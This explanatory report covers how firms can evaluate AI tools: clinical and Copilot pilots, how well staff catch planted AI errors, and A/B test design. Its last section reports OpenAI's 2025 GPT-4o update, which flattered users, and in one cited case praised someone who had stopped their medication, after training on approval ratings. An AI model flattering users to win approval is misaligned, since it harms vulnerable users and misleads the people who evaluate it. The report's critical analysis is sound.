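The trial was also too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none, although its results make a halving of treatment failures unlikely. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. In the pilot, the tool reduced treatment errors by 13%, and the same reduction in failures would lower the rate only to about 1.7%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

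A third possibility is that clinicians wrote better notes without giving much better care. The pilot's raters saw only the notes. An officer who always checks a child's breathing, but records it only when the tool prompts them to, would score better without doing anything differently. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 31.8%. By the end of the pilot, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. In the trial, officers with the tool again wrote better notes, but the researchers saw no clear change in correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or referral of malnourished children. Some of those groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that care stayed the same.

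The tool or its use may also have changed between the studies. The pilot used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Agweyu and colleagues report that the trial used a May 2025 release, but it cannot have been used for the patients they enrolled in April. Clinicians may have acted on the advice less often in the trial. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. In the pilot, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, it took 11 minutes in both groups. If the two studies measured time the same way, officers in the trial spent less time responding to alerts.

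Weaker use cannot be the full explanation, because the notes did improve in the trial. The odds that reviewers found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34). But nobody can say how much the pilot's coaching would have added, because Penda coached every clinician who had the tool, all at the same time, just after its engineers had made the software faster. To separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software, Penda would have had to coach a random half of those clinicians.

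Some clinicians in the trial's control group may also have learned from the tool already, because the trial began four days after the pilot ended, in the same network. During the pilot, the share of visits in which AI Consult gave a red alert at its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If some of them were then in the control group, their improvement would have made the tool look less useful.

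### What the first version taught Penda

Penda had introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024, in which clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, gave 85 of the responses one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. These results alone would have given Penda little reason to change the tool, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

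In the second version, the tool checks every visit automatically. Penda needed several attempts to find the right moment for this check. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan, and changing it was awkward. The tool now runs whenever the clinician finishes one part of the record and moves to the next. Early testers also sat waiting to see whether an alert would appear, so the team added the green tick.

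The pilot then exposed problems that Penda's own testing had missed. Responses became too slow to be useful when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda's staff learned this only by sitting with clinicians as they worked. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Penda also tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. It could measure this for clinicians without the tool too, because AI Consult ran in shadow during their visits. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups. Without the shadow data, Penda might have credited the tool for the 60% or more of visits that ended with no unresolved red alert, even though clinicians who never saw the alerts did about as well.

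From March, Penda coached clinicians, discussed good examples in training sessions and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed near 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month (-3.0 to 11.1) to 12.7% afterwards. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may explain part of the increase. Readers should also treat the fall in unresolved alerts with some caution, because the model classifies alerts as resolved or unresolved, and clinicians who know they are ranked may learn to write whatever gets an alert marked as resolved.

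### How an ordinary pilot can mislead

Penda's pilot had a randomly chosen comparison group, which many pilots lack. Suppose the lender asks for volunteers and five of its thirty loan officers come forward. They are among its best, with 4% of the loans they approve ending in default, against 5.2% for the other 25. Even if the new tool has no effect, the pilot group will have a lower default rate than everyone else. Comparing the volunteers with their own past results would remove this error, but if the economy improved during the pilot, the lender would credit the tool for the improvement. It is safer to recruit ten volunteers and randomly choose which five get the tool first. The result would apply only to volunteers, so the lender would still have to find out how reluctant officers would use the tool.

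Managers also tend to choose sites where a pilot will run smoothly. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, with 3,549 staff. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, but the trial covered central office roles and left out frontline staff such as those in job centres. A well-run site can also make a tool look less useful than it would be elsewhere. Penda already had regular audits, peer review and feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement than at a weaker clinic.

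A pilot can mislead if it includes extra support that later disappears. Penda tested the software together with coaching, so another clinic that buys only the software should not expect the same result. A short pilot can also miss later changes. Penda's main period lasted seven weeks, and towards its end the clinicians who had left the most red alerts unresolved were getting worse again. A three-month pilot at the lender would end before most bad loans had defaulted.

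Finally, people can decide what counts as success after seeing the results. If the lender's pilot makes decisions faster, leaves defaults unchanged and increases complaints, a manager who likes the tool can point to the speed and call the pilot a success. The UK government's cross-department trial of Copilot aimed to improve efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction, but its stated objective included no numerical target for any of them. Microsoft, which sells the tool, reports that nine of the twelve participating departments kept their licences. With no threshold set beforehand, it is hard to know what result would have persuaded those departments to give up the tool.

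### When people feel faster than they are

That cross-department trial is best known for finding that Copilot saved staff 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) based that figure on a survey. About 20,000 civil servants had the tool for three months, and 7,115 answered the survey near the end. They chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts counted the top range as 60 minutes and used the midpoint of each of the others, then averaged the answers.

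There was no comparison group, and people who found Copilot useful may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who did not reply had saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 people would be about 9 minutes. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the average depends on the missing replies. Respondents also had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, which is a larger problem.

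The Department for Business and Trade examined its own 1,000 licences more closely. It gave about 70% of them to volunteers and assigned the rest at random. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff recorded each task in a diary for a week. Analysts counted time as lost if the person did not use Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. They still found small savings on most tasks, and 72% of respondents were satisfied, but there was no evidence that the savings made the department more productive. This doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because only 32% of participants returned a diary, and only a focus group of six represented the colleagues without Copilot who said they had noticed no improvement.

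A pilot that only asks participants for their opinion can report a substantial gain even when the tool slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. According to the hours they recorded, tasks took 19% longer with AI (2% to 39%).

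The study used AI tools from the first half of 2025, so its 19% slowdown is a result for older tools. It still shows that satisfied users can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hinders them. The same caution applies at Penda, where every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care. They may be right, but their answers don't prove it.

When METR tried to repeat the experiment, starting in August 2025, it had trouble keeping a comparison group without AI. METR (2026) reports that some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

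The new data suggest that AI now saves time, but the estimates are uncertain. With AI, the ten programmers who returned from the first study took 18% less time on tasks (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers this very weak evidence about the size of the effect. It thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI seemed most useful.

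A firm that wants a comparison group should therefore create one before staff come to depend on a tool. It can draw lots for the order in which teams get access, so that nobody has to give up a tool they already use. It should also decide whether to measure speed or value, because AI can change which tasks people choose, as METR (2026) points out in a separate survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard that would have taken far too long by hand. Counting all the hours of manual work as time saved would exaggerate the benefit if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI.

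### What to settle before the pilot starts

The lender's plan should begin with the comparison. For example, the lender could randomly choose 15 of the 30 officers to see the recommendations for six months, while the system runs in shadow for the others. Officers with the tool should get only as much training and support as the lender could afford to give everyone later. The plan should also specify the model version and what happens if the supplier updates it halfway through.

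The main outcome has to be something that officers cannot improve just by changing how they record their work or whom they turn away. The default rate on approved loans is unsuitable because officers could lower it by refusing more people. Profit per application would be better, since refusing good borrowers would reduce it. Before the pilot, the lender would have to work out whether 30 officers and six months of loans are enough to detect the effect it hopes for. It would then have to wait for repayments, perhaps for a year after the last pilot loan. Reviewers' ratings of the decisions can provide an early signal, but Penda's results show why they shouldn't replace the main outcome.

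The lender then sets a threshold for failure, and might decide to drop the tool unless profit per application rises by at least 3%. It also needs guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse whatever the main result. It could pause the pilot if the approval rate for applicants in any district falls more than three percentage points below the rate for officers without the tool.

The plan should also cover an inconclusive result, like the one from the Kenyan trial. The researchers decided not to extend that trial because detecting a change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. That may be a reasonable bet at four cents per patient and with no safety problem found, but it relies on better notes and low cost, not on the outcome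 the researchers had chosen as the main test. A firm that would accept such evidence should say so before the pilot starts.

Someone other than the manager who proposed the tool should have the authority to stop the pilot. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and received reports of serious events within 48 hours of the investigators learning of them. The board could recommend that the researchers change, suspend or end the trial. A firm's plan should name the person who must act on such a recommendation.

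That person may have to decide whether to intervene in the comparison group. During Penda's pilot, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician without the tool. AI Consult, running in shadow, logged several red alerts calling for closer examination, but the clinician could not see them, and the patient died. Penda later concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if someone had seen and followed them. If Penda had shown clinicians the most serious shadow alerts, some patients might have been safer, but the comparison group would no longer have been working without the tool. An organisation should decide which alerts justify breaking the comparison before it enrols the first patient.

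## How can a firm tell whether its staff catch the AI's errors?

A firm that leaves the final decision to people relies on them to notice when the AI is wrong. The override rate is the easiest figure to check because the logs already contain it, but it counts useful and harmful overrides alike.

Suppose the lender's AI gives wrong recommendations on 500 of 10,000 applications, and the officers override it on 1,000. "Wrong" means that a careful reader of the file would disagree, since no officer could have known that a borrower would lose her job a year later. If the officers catch 60% of the errors, 300 of their overrides are right, 700 are needless and 200 errors get through. A much better or much worse team could make the same number of overrides.

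| Errors caught | Right overrides | Needless overrides | Errors that pass | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| 60% | 300 | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| 10% | 50 | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |

The team in the bottom row could get the same result by overriding every tenth file without reading it. All three teams also end with more wrong decisions than the 500 the AI would have made alone, because each team overrides 1,000 decisions and at least 500 of those must have been right. The officers may still be worth having if the errors they catch are serious. In the middle row they prevent 300 errors but make 700 needless overrides, so they do more good than harm if a missed error is more than two and a third times as harmful as a needless override.

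If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that officers catch, and $f$ the share of correct recommendations that they override, the override rate is

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f .$$

The logs give only $r$. If it falls from 10% to 6%, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading.

How often staff follow an AI's advice can be a poor guide to whether they catch its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, others from a model that used both, and all were told which kind they had. They followed the two models equally often, although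 the second shifted their choices against women and Italians. They also overrode a lot of good advice. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, yet on average those with AI earned no more than those without.

### Planting known errors

To measure detection, the firm needs cases in which it already knows that the recommendation is wrong, and it can create them.

The lender might plant 100 errors a month, in 1% of applications. Two senior officers first agree on the right answer for a real application. The system then shows the officer handling it the opposite recommendation on the usual screen. An override counts as a catch. If the officer accepts the recommendation, the software holds the decision before any letter or payment goes out and substitutes the senior officers' answer. The lender has to test this hold on dummy applications first, because a planted error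 that gets through harms a real applicant.

Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, which the lender knows from its replay and shadow runs. In some cases, the model might treat an annual income as monthly, a mistake that is plain from the file. In others, it might recommend approval without flagging a doubtful payslip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both failures in people who use automated systems: acting on bad advice and overlooking problems that the system did not flag.

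If the officers catch 60 of the first 100 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%. Comparing types of error takes longer. After three months the lender would have planted 300 errors. If these were split equally among three types, it could estimate the detection rate for each to within about ten percentage points.

The lender should also record how busy each officer was and how long they had done the job. Each of the 30 officers handles about 16 applications a working day. Busy days may bring harder files, so the lender could randomly assign officers either 12 or 20 files a day and compare the share of planted errors each group catches. Senior officers also need to review a random sample of ordinary overrides, since an officer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

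Staff should know that the lender plants errors, but not in which files. If the programme were secret, officers would probably discover it once one of them asked a colleague about a strange recommendation. After that, they might suspect a test whenever the AI made a real error. Telling staff affects the result, because people who expect a test may read more carefully. But if the programme is permanent, they work under that expectation every day, so the share of planted errors they catch reflects their normal work for as long as the programme runs.

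The lender shouldn't use the results to rank or punish individuals. An officer would see about 40 planted errors a year, and one who caught 24 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 45% to 74%. The results are more useful for giving officers quick feedback. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to override. After a planted error, the lender can tell an officer the same day whether their decision was right.

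### What happens when people get wrong advice

Hospitals can hardly plant errors in real patients' care, so researchers use written cases. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a random half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

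Physicians offered sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

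This gap arose partly because the faulty advice misled some physicians, and partly because the whole group went without the good advice that the others received in three of the cases. A doctor who ignored every faulty recommendation could still have scored lower than a colleague who received a correct one. Showing that wrong advice is worse than none requires an unaided group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

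Experience helps staff catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced staff can miss many of them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A lender that tested only its senior officers would probably overestimate how well its staff as a whole catch errors.

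Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice that contradicted their first answer in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice, which the lender would count as a needless override, more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

The setting probably explains some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several of the studies showing automation bias had used online workers with little stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their own work. The physician trial is an exception, but its doctors were not treating real patients. Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than the lender's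 5%, and people who rarely see an error may look less hard for one. A firm therefore can't assume that its staff will catch errors at the rate found in a published experiment.

### Comparing the human, the AI and the two together

Planted errors show whether officers catch mistakes, but not whether officers decide better with the AI than without it, or whether the AI would do better alone. Answering those questions requires outcomes, which the lender never sees for refused applicants. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how to make the comparison when some outcomes are missing.

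*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge decided at a first hearing whether to release the arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates risk scores from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns them into a recommendation. Cases were assigned at random to have the judge see that recommendation or not. A judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then commits a new offence, or by requiring cash from someone who would not have committed one. Only the first kind of mistake is visible in the records.

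Randomisation avoids the second problem. Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, the judge must be needlessly demanding cash from fewer of them in that group.

The lender could apply this by showing officers the recommendation in a random 5,000 of its 10,000 applications. Suppose they approve 3,000 of the others, of whom 150 default and 2,850 repay. With the recommendation they approve 3,100, of whom 140 default and 2,960 repay. They made 10 fewer bad loans and lent to 110 more good borrowers, so they must have wrongly refused about 110 fewer. The lender learns this without knowing how many good applicants either group refused. If $B$ is the number of approved borrowers who default, $G$ the number who repay, and $\ell$ the cost of refusing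 a good applicant relative to that of a default, the change in losses is

$$\Delta = (B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}) - \ell\,(G_{\text{with}} - G_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\ell = 1$ the result is $-10 - 110 = -120$, or 120 fewer wrong decisions. With $\ell = \tfrac14$ the gain equals avoiding 37.5 defaults. Even with 5,000 applications in each group, the 110 could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 210 because of chance.

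According to counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, the Dane County judge's decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore moved some decisions towards it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The analysis also found no clear sign that the judge was choosing the right recommendations to override, so a court could not take the 24.5% alone as evidence that its judge was keeping the algorithm in check.

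No group in the trial had the PSA deciding alone, so comparing it with the judge depends on the cases where the two disagreed. When the PSA recommended cash and the judge released the person, the records show which was right. When the PSA recommended release and the judge demanded cash, the outcome of release is unknown. This happened in 9.4% of cases where the judge did not see the recommendation and 7.4% where the judge did. The researchers calculated a range covering every possible outcome in those cases. Across that range, the PSA alone would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judge did. The judge alone was the better choice if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better.

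The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision, so the person must not know whether the judge saw it. It also assumes that one case does not influence the next, although a judge who sees many scores may learn from them and apply the lesson in cases without a score. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible. They defined a correct decision by what would happen if the person were released, regardless of what cash bail itself might prevent or cause.

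The data were interim, from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method. The PSA is a simple scoring formula, so the result doesn't show how a judge would use a stronger system. The result does fit the wider evidence in criminal justice, which Dyevre (2026) reviewed in *Man and Machine*, concluding that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

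### Training, explanations and fewer alerts

When staff miss the AI's errors, more training may not be enough. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Explanations can make staff less likely to catch an AI's errors. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that clinicians may trust an AI more when it gives reasons, even if it is wrong. In the hiring and lending experiment, participants could see how much gender and nationality counted in each recommendation, yet they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

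Another remedy is to show advice only when the model is fairly certain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more cases of illness. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A loan officer could make the same mistake when the system gives no recommendation, so the lender should test how staff respond to missing recommendations as well as wrong ones.

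Warnings about particular recommendations look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 trained physicians used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

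None of these measures gives reviewers more time. If checking a loan file properly takes 20 minutes, 16 files take five hours and 20 minutes. If the lender halves the team because the AI has made the work faster, each officer has 32 files, which take more than ten and a half hours. Many files would then get only a glance, however well trained the officers were. TechDispatch (2025), a regulator's paper on human oversight, lists wrong assumptions behind such arrangements, including that operators are able to do the task.

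Small amounts of effort matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If the lender's staff can accept a recommendation with one click but must justify an override in writing, the lender is discouraging them from correcting errors.

The lender could also have officers decide before they see the AI's recommendation and send disagreements to a second officer. At the shadow run's rate of 950 disagreements a month, this would add about 32 files to each officer's 333. The AI could not influence the first officer's decision, but if both made the same error, the file would not go to a second officer.

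### Whether skills fade

A team that catches errors today may lose the ability after years of relying on the AI. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced a tool that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, and it covered only about three months before and three months after the tool was introduced.

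People may also try less hard while the AI is there. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters, in which those with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with poor AI or none. This was a drop in effort during one task, and it might end as soon as the AI was removed. Neither study followed people over years of use, so how much skill they lose in the long run is still unknown.

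The lender can watch for it by withholding the recommendation in a random 5% of applications, about 17 a month for each officer. Senior officers then review 100 of these files a month, mixed with others, without knowing which are which. With 1,200 reviews a year, the lender could tell whether a rise in bad unaided decisions from 6% to 9% was more than chance. The unaided files also give officers regular practice, which they will need when the AI is off. The first round of reviews must happen before the AI goes live, because afterwards nobody can measure how well officers decided before they had it.

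## When can the result of an A/B test be trusted?

Suppose the lender wants to replace its model with a new version and runs an A/B test first. For each application, software randomly chooses whether the officer sees the recommendation of the old version (arm A) or the new one (arm B). The applicants in the two arms should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If arm B has fewer defaults than arm A, and the difference is larger than chance can explain, the new version is the likely cause.

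This reasoning can fail in several ways, most of which the lender has to prevent before the first application arrives.

### What to assign and what to measure

The lender can assign applicants, officers or whole branches to each version. Assigning applicants gives it 10,000 units a month, but each officer then works with both versions and may apply what they learn from one to files assigned to the other. Assigning officers reduces this problem but leaves only 30 units.

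The lender then picks one main measure. As in the pilot, profit per application is a safer choice than the default rate on approved loans. The lender also sets a limit for each guardrail metric, such as the share of applicants who complain.

A test can pass a guardrail because it is too small to detect harm. Suppose 1% of applicants complain and the lender will not accept more than 1.5%. With 1,000 applicants and 10 complaints in each arm, the new version's true complaint rate could still be almost a percentage point higher than the old one's. With 10,000 applicants and 100 complaints in each arm, the lender can rule out a rise of half a point. A guardrail should therefore require evidence that the harm is below the limit, not just a failure to detect harm.

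### How many loans the test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, each arm needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases, where $p$ is the current rate and $d$ is the smallest difference the lender wants to detect. The 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good.

| Fall in defaults to detect | Approved loans per arm | Months of approvals, both arms |
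|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 7,600 | 2.5 |
| 5% to 4.5% | 30,400 | 10 |
| 5% to 4.75% | 121,600 | 41 |

Halving the difference that the test must detect quadruples the number of loans it needs. The lender also has to wait for defaults to appear, so a test of the middle row could take almost two years, and the supplier may have replaced both versions by then. The lender could get an earlier answer from missed payments in the first three months, provided it has used old loans to check that these predict default.

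When the outcome is an amount of money, the variance $\sigma^2$ replaces $p(1-p)$. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit, a default costs four and a refusal earns nothing. If defaults fall from 5% to 4.5% and approvals stay the same, profit per application rises from 0.450 to 0.465 units. Detecting that rise with this safer measure takes about 60,300 applications per arm, or twelve months of applications, which is two months longer than with the other measure.

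### Assigning officers instead of applicants

Loans approved by the same officer resemble each other, because some officers are stricter or more skilled than others. Each extra loan from the same officer therefore adds less information than a loan from a new one. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\,r ,$$

where $m$ is the number of loans per officer and $r$ is the correlation between loans from the same officer. With 200 loans per officer and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 2.99. Each arm then needs about 91,000 loans instead of 30,400, and at 200 loans each, that means about 455 officers per arm.

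The lender has 30 officers, and running the test for longer barely helps. An officer approves about 200 loans a month, so after six months $m$ is 1,200 and the design effect is 13. The 18,000 loans in each arm then carry as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. With 15 officers in each arm, the six-month test could reliably detect only a fall in defaults from 5% to about 2.7% or lower. At this default rate, even a correlation of 0.01 means that officers' long-run default rates typically differ from the average by about two percentage points.

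The main remedy is to compare each officer with themselves. Every officer uses version A in some weeks and version B in others, in random order, so that lasting differences between officers cancel out. This works less well if officers remember what they learned from B when they go back to A.

### When one arm affects the other

Suppose the lender has money for 1,500 loans a week and the new version recommends more approvals. Arm B approves 800 loans, which leaves money for only 700 in arm A. Statisticians call this effect of one arm on the other interference. The new version appears to produce 100 more loans a week, but the lender would still make 1,500 if it adopted the new version for everyone.

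Separate budgets would solve the problem here. Where the arms cannot be separated, a firm can use a switchback test, in which everyone uses version A for one period and version B for another. Ride-hailing companies do this because two pricing systems running at once would compete for the same drivers. The lender could group the weeks in pairs and toss a coin to decide which version goes first in each pair. It should leave out the first day or two after each switch, when officers are still finishing files they began under the other version. The sample is smaller because the unit is now the week, so 40 weeks give 40 units however many applications arrive.

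The models can also affect each other. If the new version approves a kind of applicant that the old one refuses, and the supplier retrains both on all the repayments, the old version will learn from loans it would have refused. The old version then improves because of the new one, and the gap between the arms shrinks. The lender can freeze both models during the test, or have the supplier train each only on data from its own arm.

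### When to stop, and how to read the result

A manager who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will often choose a version that is no better. If the versions are equally good, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of finding a false difference from 5% to about 14%, and ten checks raise it to about 19%. The manager can fix the end date in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall risk at 5%. Checks for serious harm can be more frequent, since stopping a test unnecessarily usually does less damage than letting harm continue.

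Early results can also reflect novelty. Officers may study a new screen closely in the first fortnight and then stop reading it, or dislike it until they get used to it. The lender should plot the difference week by week and give most weight to the later weeks.

A new version can improve the average result and still harm one group. Suppose the overall approval rate rises from 60% to 61%, while in a district with 5% of the applicants it falls from 60% to 50%. To detect that fall, the lender needs about 384 applicants from the district in each arm, which takes a month and a half. Detecting the same fall in a group that makes up 1% of applicants takes almost eight months. The lender has to name these groups beforehand, because if it tests 20 unaffected groups at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear harmed by chance.

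The lender counts every application in the arm to which the software assigned it, even if the officer ignored the recommendation. Otherwise it would be comparing the kinds of applications on which officers chose to use each version. It should also check that the applications were split as planned. If 10,000 applications divide into 5,200 and 4,800 instead of evenly, the assignment software is almost certainly faulty, since chance would produce a gap that large about once in 16,000 tests.

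### How a flattering chatbot won its test

Even a test that avoids all these errors can support a bad decision if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, after favourable A/B tests, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could harm them.

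OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, the team added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

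*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested new versions of ChatGPT. Engineers produced many candidates and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety for A/B tests. In those tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tries out each version by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check", thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

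OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers followed the good numbers from users despite a warning from experts.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and some published more worrying exchanges. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one in which a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

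The rollback restored another flawed version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March, and that chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG had been the default before HH, and an A/B test against the current version can show whether the new one is better or worse, but not whether both are bad.

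### What OpenAI's measures missed

OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. All three show whether people like the chatbot now. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings were weaker evidence still because OpenAI had also used such ratings to train the model. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

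Usage is an ambiguous measure too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may only be because lonely people use it more. Still, a higher return rate, which OpenAI counted as a success, could mean either that the product is more useful or that more people depend on it.

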